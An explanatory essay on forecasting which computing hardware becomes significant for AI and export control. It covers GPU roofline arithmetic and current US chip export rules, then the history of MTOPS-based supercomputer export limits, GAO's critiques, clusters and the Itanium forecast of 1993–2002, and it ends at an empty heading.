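# Forecasting which computing hardware will become significant for AI and export control

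## AI chips, export controls and what there is to predict

Engineers designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images for computer games by doing many small calculations at once. Researchers began using GPUs to train AI systems in about 2010, and since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China.

Spillover is the use of hardware for an important purpose that its makers did not build it for. It complicates export controls, the rules by which a government decides which goods may leave the country and who may receive them. Officials have to specify the hardware a rule covers before they know how people will use the next few years' chips. Each list of controlled computers is therefore partly a forecast, which anyone can check later. Checking it requires some knowledge of which properties of a chip matter for AI and how the rules work.

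### What a neural network asks of a chip

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables, or matrices. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through one matrix after another. To compute each output number, the chip multiplies every number in the list by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. A matrix with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs holds 100 million weights, so passing one token through it takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. This operation, called matrix multiplication, makes up most of the computation.

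Those multiplications can all be done at the same time. A CPU, the general-purpose processor of a computer, handles long chains of varied steps well but runs fairly few steps at a time, while a GPU runs thousands at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GPUs suit AI better than CPUs. In 2017 NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, began adding circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic. Each of the first of these circuits did 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock. Chips that speed up one class of calculation are called accelerators, and an AI accelerator speeds up the arithmetic of neural networks.

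The weights also have to reach the arithmetic circuits from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. This is the case for the matrix above on an H100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2022. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Google DeepMind published in 2025, gives the chip's peak speed as about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chip and memory, is 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At two bytes each, the weights take up 200 million bytes, so the chip needs about 60 microseconds to fetch them but only 0.2 microseconds to do the 200 million operations. For a single token, the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed would finish no sooner.

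When the chip processes 1,000 tokens together, it fetches each weight once and uses it 1,000 times. The fetching still takes little more than 60 microseconds, but the arithmetic now takes about 200, so faster memory would hardly help. The arithmetic starts to take longer than the fetching at roughly 300 tokens.

Engineers put this in general form with a quantity they call arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. For B tokens and a matrix of D by F weights, with 16-bit numbers throughout, it is

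2BDF ÷ (2BD + 2DF + 2BF),

which comes to roughly B as long as B is much smaller than D and F. The chip has a ratio of its own, peak operations per second divided by memory bandwidth. If the calculation's intensity falls below the chip's ratio, memory sets the pace; above it, arithmetic does. The attainable speed is the smaller of two numbers, the chip's peak and its bandwidth times the intensity. This is the roofline model.

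The ratio varies a good deal between processors. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates it for a simple CPU, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) for the A100, the GPU that came before the H100. The TPU is Google's AI accelerator.

| Processor | Peak, trillion operations/s | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes/s | Operations per byte at the changeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example CPU | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
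| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 2 | 156 |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 0.82 | 240 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |

A calculation that does 200 operations per byte keeps an A100 fully busy, but on an H100 it is limited by memory speed. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) gives this as one reason why performance is hard to predict from one generation of GPUs to the next.

### Training and inference

During training, the chip runs existing text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights. All the text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 200 or more operations per byte for a typical training pass, enough that an A100 is limited by its arithmetic speed.

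Inference means running the finished model, and it has two phases. In the first, the model reads the user's prompt. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe this phase as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic. In the second, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 billion bytes. For one user, the chip must read all of those bytes and do about 140 billion operations to produce each new token, or about one operation per byte. At that ratio, an A100 would use about 0.6% of its arithmetic capacity.

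Serving many users together helps because they share the weights. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, the stored results from earlier tokens, which the chip has to read again for every new token, so this part of the work stays memory-limited however many users the chip serves. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that for one small model, Llama 2 7B, the weights take 13.4 billion bytes, while the cache for a 128,000-token conversation would take 68.7 billion. The model can't actually handle a conversation that long, but the figure shows how the cache grows.

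Training relies mainly on arithmetic speed and generating answers relies mainly on memory, but this distinction is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates long attempts at a problem and learns from their scores. *EfficientRollout* (2026) identifies generating those attempts as the main source of delay in this kind of training. Arithmetic speed is therefore probably a less accurate measure of what training needs than it was a few years ago.

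Large models also need interconnect, the links that let many chips work on one task. The 140-billion-byte model above does not fit in the memory of a single A100. When two chips split a matrix, each computes partial results and sends them to the other over a link that is far slower than memory. In the example from How To Scale Your Model, a TPU must do about 4,400 operations for every byte it sends to avoid waiting for the link, compared with 240 for every byte from its own memory. According to Ma and Patterson, training sends big blocks of data and needs bandwidth, whereas a model writing an answer sends small messages often, so the delay on each message matters more.

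### How an export control works

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled goods and require licences for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for civilian goods with military uses.

Each entry on the list has a number and usually a technical threshold. Entry 3A991.p, from October 2022, covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second or exchange at least 150 billion bytes a second with other chips, according to a summary by the export control office at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. The entry for the most advanced AI chips, 3A090, uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

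Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on its destination. The buyer can matter too. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that face their own restrictions. For example, according to a notice on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics (HK) went onto the list with a licence requirement for every item under US export rules, whatever its speed.

An export that needs a licence can still be approved, depending on the review policy, which can range from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China and Macau from the first policy to the second. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as NVIDIA's H200. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half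 of those to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. The H200 stayed on the list and still needed a licence, so someone tracking only list entries and thresholds would have missed the change.

A rule can also depend on how a chip is used. For years, a Chinese company could rent time in a third country on chips that it could not have bought, because renting a chip did not count as exporting it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this interpretation to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence when they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered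 in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s at peak speed.

### Why governments chose hardware

BIS (2022) justified its first controls on AI chips by citing China's military modernisation and what advanced computing could add to it. This explains the concern about AI but not why BIS chose to control chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had already argued for controlling chips in 2020, largely because the alternatives, general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms, make poor targets.

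*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest version of the case. It compares computing power, or compute, with data, algorithms and skilled people on four properties, and only compute scores high on all four. First, outsiders can detect large-scale AI work because it needs thousands of chips in big buildings that draw a lot of power. Second, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Third, chips can be counted and have specifications that anyone can measure. Fourth, very few companies can make the best chips. At the time, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML built. Algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them for almost nothing once they are public, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict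 one for encryption.

Much of this argument holds up, but its point about measurement is weaker than it looks. Peak speed is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to an A100's performance on a job that uses only 0.6% of that peak. Sastry and colleagues also concede that small specialised systems, including military ones, may need too little compute for such controls to catch. Their argument is about chips that everyone already knows to be important, so it offers little help in spotting the next ones.

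### What counts as significant hardware

Hardware is significant if it is hard to replace and either much AI computing or a military capability depends on it. Power cables do not qualify because many firms make them, even though every data centre depends on them.

GPUs clearly meet the first condition. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since a company that builds accelerators for its own data centres may never record a sale, but an 80% share leaves a wide margin for error. On the second condition, CSET estimated in 2020 that the same AI application could cost tens to thousands of times more on older AI chips or general-purpose chips. At their historical pace of improvement, CPUs would take 26 years to match an AI chip that is a thousand times as efficient.

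Neither condition is permanent. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed NVIDIA's lead in GPU performance, but not by enough to change the market much. Even a slow, cheap processor is significant if a weapon depends on it and the weapon's makers cannot easily find a substitute.

### Four things to predict

A hardware forecast can be about which type will matter, which of its properties will matter, when it will pass a given threshold, or how much capability it will give. A rule can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so it makes sense to score them separately.

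An entry on an export control list is a prediction about which type of hardware will matter. It can be wrong by leaving out hardware that later becomes important, or by covering hardware that never does.

Setting a threshold also requires predicting which chip properties will matter. The limits in the 2022 entry that Berkeley Lab summarised were based on arithmetic speed and links between chips, while the January 2026 review policy uses arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would let through a chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, which might be what a company needs to serve a language model. Chip designers also misjudge which properties will matter. Ma and Patterson recount how two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, filled their chips with SRAM, the fast but bulky memory inside the processor itself. Language models became too large for it,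 and both companies later had to add ordinary external memory.

Timing looks like the easiest of the four to predict, because the trends are fairly steady. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth and capacity took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. If these trends continue, chips will reach a threshold set at ten times today's best in a little under five years for arithmetic speed, but in about eleven for memory bandwidth. A forecaster who is wrong about which property the threshold will use could therefore be wrong about the date by around six years. Estimates of the trends also vary. Some earlier studies put the growth of 16-bit speed 26 to 37 percentage points lower, partly because they counted different chips and treated NVIDIA's matrix circuits separately.

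Capability is much harder to predict. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent changes to US policy could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. How much better an AI system or a weapon would become as a result also depends on the algorithms, the data, the number of chips and how well people use them. Algorithms improve every year, so the same hardware can do more. BIS justified its 2022 controls by what China's military might do with advanced computing, so the case for them rests on a prediction about capability, and a chip's specifications are only a small part of what that prediction requires.

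## Forecast-based limits on supercomputer exports, 1993–1998

In the 1980s the United States controlled supercomputer exports by name. Under a 1984 agreement, American and Japanese officials kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines and coordinated their export. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with an export threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Any computer at or above that speed counted as a supercomputer.

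By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was already building workstations that exceeded the limit, and one of its employees asked President Clinton in person to raise it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS that September. After talks with Japan, it compromised on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. (*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) gives the 1993 figure as 2,000, but that was only the proposal.) In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study at Stanford University to provide a firmer basis for the next limit. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had about three months to complete it.

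### What an MTOPS rating measures

The limit was based on composite theoretical performance, which is measured in MTOPS, according to WKU's *Export acronyms*, a university glossary. The calculation takes the peak speed of each computing element (a part of the machine that performs arithmetic), adjusts it for the length of the numbers the element handles, and combines the results into one figure. Today's measure for AI chips, TPP, also combines peak speed with number length.

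The Cray C90, a leading supercomputer of the time, shows how the combining worked. Goodman and colleagues list it at 1,437 MTOPS with one processor, 10,625 with eight and 21,125 with sixteen. Eight processors rated separately would total 11,496, so the formula gave less than full credit for the extra ones. All three ratings fit a straight line:

rating = 125 + 1,312.5 × number of processors

Each additional processor therefore added about 91% of the first one's score. The eight-processor machine was rated at 10.6 billion operations a second. An H100 GPU performs more than 90,000 times as many, though on numbers with fewer bits.

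Because the rating depended only on hardware, an official could calculate it without running a program, but it was a poor guide to performance on real work. On weather forecasting, the eight-processor C90 sustained about 3 billion operations a second, less than a third of its rating. In another test, engineers ran a weather model on up to sixteen linked workstations of roughly 40 MTOPS each. Together the workstations had more theoretical speed than one 500-MTOPS Cray processor, but they took four times as long because they spent so much time exchanging data over a slow network.

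### Three premises and two bounds

Goodman and colleagues began with what has to be true for a computer limit to make sense. They named three premises:

- There are important national security problems that people cannot solve, or can solve only badly, without high-performance computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
- The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

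There is reason to control supercomputer exports only if someone needs the computers and an adversary could use them. Even then, controls are of little use if governments cannot control the machines.

Goodman and colleagues then quantified two of these premises. Controllability set a lower bound, the speed below which computers had spread too widely to control. Military need set an upper bound, the speed at which the requirements of important applications began. A limit between the two would be enforceable and would still protect those applications. They did not quantify foreign countries' ability to use the machines, but supplied a general table of it and left the detailed judgement to policymakers and the intelligence agencies.

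### The lower bound

The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that either governments could not keep track of or countries of concern already had. Russia, China and India had built parallel computers, which get their speed from many processors working at once. By 1995, however, Western machines that were hard to control had overtaken them, so those machines set the bound.

How hard a computer is to control depends mostly on commercial factors. Small machines are easy to move, old ones get resold, and dealers may not tell the manufacturer where a computer went. The number sold also matters, although companies' estimates of when they would lose track ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. Upgrades were a particular problem. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge for $128,000 and an eighteen-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer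 could buy a small version, below the limit, and later plug in more processor boards without the manufacturer knowing. Goodman and colleagues therefore considered how fast a model could become, not only how fast it was when it left the factory.

The authors assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once a large number were in use and a second-hand market had formed. The computers that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were therefore the ones companies were introducing in 1995, so the authors could base much of their forecast on current products. The two-year delay was the forecast's weak point, because workstation manufacturers often made 70–90% of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years. The authors conceded that some models might become uncontrollable after only one year.

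The bound was rising because supercomputer makers were combining microprocessors designed for workstations, which was much cheaper than developing their own. Cray's T3D used the Alpha processor from Digital Equipment Corporation, and IBM's SP2 used the same chips as its workstations. Goodman, Levin and colleagues had already pointed out in *High-Performance Computing* (1994) that manufacturers made such chips in volumes of 100,000 or more and that tens or hundreds of them fitted in a suitcase. They thought the software for machines with hundreds of processors would be harder to produce than the hardware.

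India had already shown that a country could build its own supercomputer from Western chips. The United States let the Indian Weather Bureau have a Cray in 1986, but with safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. The export restrictions and the price led Indian engineers to build their own machine, which they introduced in 1992.

### The upper bound

For the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 computing applications at the Defense Department. Most records covered only the computers people were using or hoped to get. For a smaller number of projects, the researchers asked the engineers in interviews what the least powerful computer that would do the job was, then looked up its MTOPS rating.

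The computer used for a project could be far more powerful than the project required. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe of 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing staff estimated that a machine of 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. Treating the mainframe's performance as the requirement would have set the requirement more than 200 times too high. Requirements also fall over time as programmers find better methods, so an application that needs a supercomputer one year may not need one later.

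This part of the study weakened the traditional case for controls, which governments had based mainly on nuclear weapons and code-breaking. The designers of the first nuclear weapons had used mechanical calculators, and in 1995 a personal computer was enough for a basic design. Designing more advanced weapons took at least 1,500 MTOPS, but computers that fast were already too common to control, and the work also required data from nuclear tests. Code-breakers who try every possible key can divide the work among many ordinary computers.

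Other military work still required more computing power. One group of applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included a shipboard system for detecting fast, low-flying missiles, for which a 7,400-MTOPS computer might be just sufficient. Another group began at about 10,000 MTOPS. Military forecasters used eight-processor C90s to predict regional weather at 45-kilometre resolution and considered them barely adequate. Some submarine design work needed the full sixteen-processor C90.

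Putting the projected lower bound beside these requirements shows how little time the limits had.

| Year | Projected lower bound, MTOPS | Work for which this speed is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | More than two-thirds of the weapons research and testing applications with data |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Very few more |
| 1997 | 7,600 | The least demanding of the group that begins near 7,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Regional military weather forecasting; simulation of nuclear blasts |

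The lower bound would pass the first group of applications in about 1997 and much of the second before the end of the decade. Goodman and colleagues expected the controls to become much less effective as a result. They did not conclude that controls would be pointless, because some applications already needed more than 20,000 MTOPS and they expected new ones to appear.

The study left the choice of limit open. A limit of 4,200 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops) would cover every computer that governments could still control, but it would soon be obsolete. Raising it to 7,000 Mtops would give up control over very few additional applications and would last through 1996. The study saw little reason to set a limit between 7,000 and 10,000 Mtops, and considered that anything higher would unnecessarily give up control over important applications. Whatever limit the government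 chose, the study recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year, because detailed projections seldom held for much longer than that.

### The limits of January 1996

President Clinton announced new limits in October 1995, a month before Stanford published the study, and they took effect in January 1996. The rules divided the world into four tiers. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the tiers as follows.

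| Tier | Countries | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Countries such as Russia, China and India | From 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users; above 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Countries the US considered terrorist | Exports essentially banned |

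The limits of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS match the levels at which the two groups of applications began. The limit of 2,000 fits the study badly, since Goodman and colleagues had concluded that computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they chose the 2,000 limit.

GAO's summary also misstates the level below which the study found control too expensive. GAO gives it as 7,000 MTOPS, but the study used its lower bound, which was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and was expected to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. A limit of 7,000 MTOPS therefore relied at least partly on the forecast.

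The number of export licences the Commerce Department approved for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 of these computers to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

The first serious failure was in identifying buyers, not in measuring speed. The tier 3 limit depended on whether a customer was civilian or military, and exporters had to decide which, sometimes without information that only the government had. Seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. According to Johnston, supporters of freer trade lost the initiative because of such revelations, after several years of winning almost every argument over computer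 exports. Congress had already passed a law in November 1997 that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country and gave the government ten days to object.

### The 1998 follow-up

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), keeping the three premises and the search for a workable range of limits. They concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Many military applications used fast computers, but it was hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that would suffer badly without a computer governments could still control.

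They expected the pressure on the limits to continue. When the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) released the study, it summarised the reasons: faster microprocessors, better links between them, designs that were easier to expand, and networks that pooled the power of smaller machines. Buyers could already get new and used high-performance computers by mail order.

According to GAO, the authors noted that officials could account for upgrades by judging each computer by the highest speed it could reach instead of its speed at export. Customers could then no longer get around the limits by buying a small version and adding processors later. This would deal with one cause of uncontrollability, but not with resale or the large number of machines. The study later provided much of the basis for the 1999 changes to the limits, according to Georgia Tech's entry for the book.

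### GAO's objections

In September 1998 GAO published its review of the 1996 decision. GAO accepted that computers were changing quickly and that upgrades and networks would make control harder. It objected to the evidence behind the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues had argued that some computers were too widespread to control at a tolerable cost, but they had not calculated that cost. Their criteria were also too vague for an official to determine when a model had become uncontrollable, since they gave a range from 200 units to several thousand. GAO also asked government agencies whether any country of concern had upgraded an American computer in violation of the rules, and the agencies provided no evidence that one had.

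GAO's other objection was that the study described only American uses of the computers, although the government had asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect suitable data. The Defense Department had not done a threat assessment either, so officials relaxed the limits without knowing what particular countries would gain.

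GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), describes a study that the Energy Department finished in June 1998. The study found that faster computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan might make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had gained new data from tests that May. Goodman and colleagues had likewise said that test data mattered more than computing power, but their method had no good way to account for new data suddenly making the same computer more useful to a country.

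GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what "available" meant. GAO looked for foreign suppliers and found few. American subsidiaries dominated overseas sales, and the other main suppliers had their own export controls. Home-built machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS in China and about 2,000 in India, though there was an unconfirmed claim of 13,000 in China. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS without restrictions from foreign sources. Commerce replied that foreign supply was a Cold War test, and that the question was whether computers were available anywhere in the world.

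This evidence is weaker against the study than it seems. Goodman and colleagues had also found that foreign machines lagged behind, but they argued that American computers would escape control through resale, dealers and upgrades, which could happen even if no other country made such machines. The absence of documented upgrades is a stronger objection, but it is hard to know how much to infer from it, because an owner could add processors without telling anyone and China had not allowed American officials to inspect the computers it bought.

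*GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing at which GAO presented its findings, includes a reply from Goodman and GAO's response. The 1995 study had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses. It described controllability as partly subjective and a matter of degree, called some of its application data inadequate, and asked the government to collect better data. Those admissions make the study more candid but do not supply the missing measurements. GAO offered no alternative limit. Its witness, Harold Johnson, told the committee that the review had examined how officials reached their decision and had not tried to determine the right limit.

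### How the forecast turned out

The Bureau of Export Administration declared the 1995 forecast a success, saying it had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. This was a much easier test than checking the forecast's actual lower bound, which was above 4,000 MTOPS for 1995 and about 7,500 by 1997.

Sales figures test the forecast more strictly, though not decisively. GAO found that about 85% of the high-performance computers American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Machines rated at 7,500 MTOPS were evidently not yet typical exports. However, the forecast concerned the speed that widely sold models could reach with more processors, while these figures describe the computers as the companies reported them. A machine sold at 3,000 MTOPS might support the forecast or count against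 it, depending on how far its owner could expand it.

The forecast of rapid growth was right. A later government review, included in BIS's online guidance, found that widely available computers had "more than exceeded our 1995 control levels". The review does not confirm when any particular speed became uncontrollable, and that cannot be settled now because nobody in 1995 had defined "uncontrollable" precisely enough.

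The method was designed mainly to predict timing, one of the four things a hardware forecast can predict. It estimated when computers of a given speed would spread too widely to control, and it sensibly looked only a few years ahead and started from products already on the market. It also partly addressed capability. The interviews showed how much computing American engineers needed for particular tasks, but a foreign team might have better algorithms, less test data or more patience. It might accept a job that took too long for an American project with expensive staff.

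The method largely took the type of hardware as given. Goodman and colleagues saw that workstation chips were becoming supercomputer parts, but they still analysed complete machines and gave limited attention to networks of separate computers. In its later *Export Controls* report, GAO called controlling individual machines ineffective because buyers could link many slower machines.

They also had to use MTOPS to describe every application, although they knew it left out much of what mattered. They recommended that a future system also consider memory size, the speed and delay of the links between processors, input and output speed, physical size, reliability and real-time response. A computer for an aircraft, for example, has to be small and withstand vibration, however fast it is. The 1996 limits still used a single measure of performance, so even a perfect forecast of MTOPS would have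 led to misjudging some of the computers that mattered.

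## Clusters, desktop computers and game consoles, 1999–2010

The export limits of 1996 made sense only while supercomputers were much faster than ordinary computers. That year, a civilian buyer in China, India or Russia needed a licence for any computer above 7,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

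To keep up, the Clinton and Bush administrations raised the limit for these "tier 3" countries five times in two and a half years.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in tier 3 countries had a lower limit than other buyers there until August 2000, when the government set a single limit for all tier 3 buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added that change to the regulations, along with a limit of 45,000 MTOPS for tier 2.

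Between July 1999 and January 2002 the limit doubled about every seven and a half months, much faster than chips improved. Officials also expected companies to put more chips into each machine, which proved harder to predict than improvements in the chips themselves.

### Limits based on manufacturers' plans

Congress required the president to justify each increase for tier 3 countries with a report on whether other countries could supply computers of that speed, every military use such computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO reviewed the two reports from 2000 and found them inadequate on all three points.

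For the August report, companies told officials what they expected to produce in the next six months. The fastest mass-market chip at the time was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The companies expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip that autumn, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. They also expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. The government set the limit just above that, at 28,000, and replaced it less than five months later.

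In 1995, Goodman and colleagues had forecast about two years ahead. A six-month forecast should be more accurate, but a limit based on one also goes out of date sooner. The August report gave military uses little attention, mentioning 22, although the 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those 172, 47 ran on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, which the new limit freed from licensing.

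### How clustering works

In December 2000, GAO called the control system ineffective, mainly because a country could build a fast computer out of slow ones that needed no licence. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported in May 1999, when the civilian limit was still 7,000 MTOPS, that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts.

A cluster is a group of separate computers, connected by a network, that work on one problem. A program divides the problem into pieces, and each computer keeps one piece in its own memory. The computers calculate, exchange the results their neighbours need, and repeat.

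How well a cluster works depends on how much data its computers have to exchange. Suppose a program simulates air flow on a three-dimensional grid, and each computer handles a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 cells. At every step it updates a million cells but sends only the values on the cube's six faces, about 60,000. With 1,000 times as many computers on the same grid, each handles a cube of 10 × 10 × 10, so it updates 1,000 cells and sends about 600 values. The number of values sent has risen from 6% to 60% of the number of cells updated, so a network that was fast enough for the small cluster may slow down the large one.

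Some military problems, such as code-breaking, need almost no data exchange between computers. Weapon designers can likewise run the same simulation on many computers with different starting values. Members of the advisory committee and a Defense Department official told GAO that clusters might not be practical for problems that programmers cannot divide, or for battlefield systems that need answers very quickly. Industry experts estimated the total market for the traditional supercomputers that suit such work at about 300 machines a year.

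The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found in February 2000 that linking computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30% to their price. Clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. The software was freely available, and universities around the world taught students how to program clusters.

Running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Livermore thought this would be less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. India's Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research already had a cluster, and an Indian computing centre on the US Entity List was advertising a design for one.

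GAO also collected ideas for a better system. Most did not address clusters, but one, analysed by Sandia National Laboratory, would have made forecasting largely unnecessary. Every six months, officials would check which American chips had entered mass production in the previous 180 days, then set the limit at a multiple of the speed of one of those chips. Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and a government official objected that the limit would have nothing to do with national security. The official's objection applied almost as well to the existing limits, which were being set from manufacturers' plans.

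### The Itanium forecast

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS relied on the Bush administration's prediction, made to Congress in December 2001, that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early in 2002. The higher limit depended almost entirely on people buying machines with many more processors. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, one Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, barely more than the 6,100-MTOPS chip in the August 2000 forecast, which had assumed four chips per computer.

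The administration named ten companies that would make these servers. GAO contacted them and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was doing so. Others said they would not introduce one in 2002, or had no plans to make one, because there was too little software and demand. A market research firm's data showed no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

The prediction had come from the industry. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a lobby group of computer companies co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs, wrote to the government asking for a higher limit. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that these servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would win sales in China if the limit stayed the same. Commerce did not formally study foreign supply. Its officials told GAO that the industry had made its case informally,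 and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

The Commerce Department's own records suggested that the market was small. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. Japan, the other main exporter, sold none of these computers to China, Russia or India that year.

Commerce replied that the market might have developed more slowly than expected, but mass-produced Itanium chips and clustering equipment would spread the same computing power anyway. The administration had given Congress a different argument, about sales of a particular kind of machine, and its report had left the effect of clusters to a later review.

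GAO had changed its emphasis too. In 2000 it said that clusters made the controls ineffective, and in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would save countries from having to build them. Commerce cited the 2000 report in response. GAO answered that clusters are slower and harder to run, and that the new limit let countries avoid those drawbacks. The two positions are consistent if the controls are meant to slow a weapons programme down, but GAO was conceding that the controls could not keep a given amount of computing power out of reach.

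Officials disagreed about how much the drawbacks of clusters mattered. The State Department argued that clusters could do the vast majority of the work, including weapons design, though somewhat more slowly. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that they did not match the overall performance of single machines. Both could be true, since a cluster can be much slower than a single machine and still finish the job. Livermore and Los Alamos, the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, were themselves moving to larger clusters.

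Large Itanium machines did reach the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) describes a Hewlett-Packard computer with up to 128 Itanium 2 processors and a Silicon Graphics one with up to about 2,000. But these were specialised products. Most companies kept buying servers with processors descended from those in personal computers, and Intel shipped its last Itanium in 2021. The administration was right that the technology would work, but wrong about the date and the size of the market. The error about market size mattered most, because the limit was based on which computers were too common to control.

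### Adjusted peak performance

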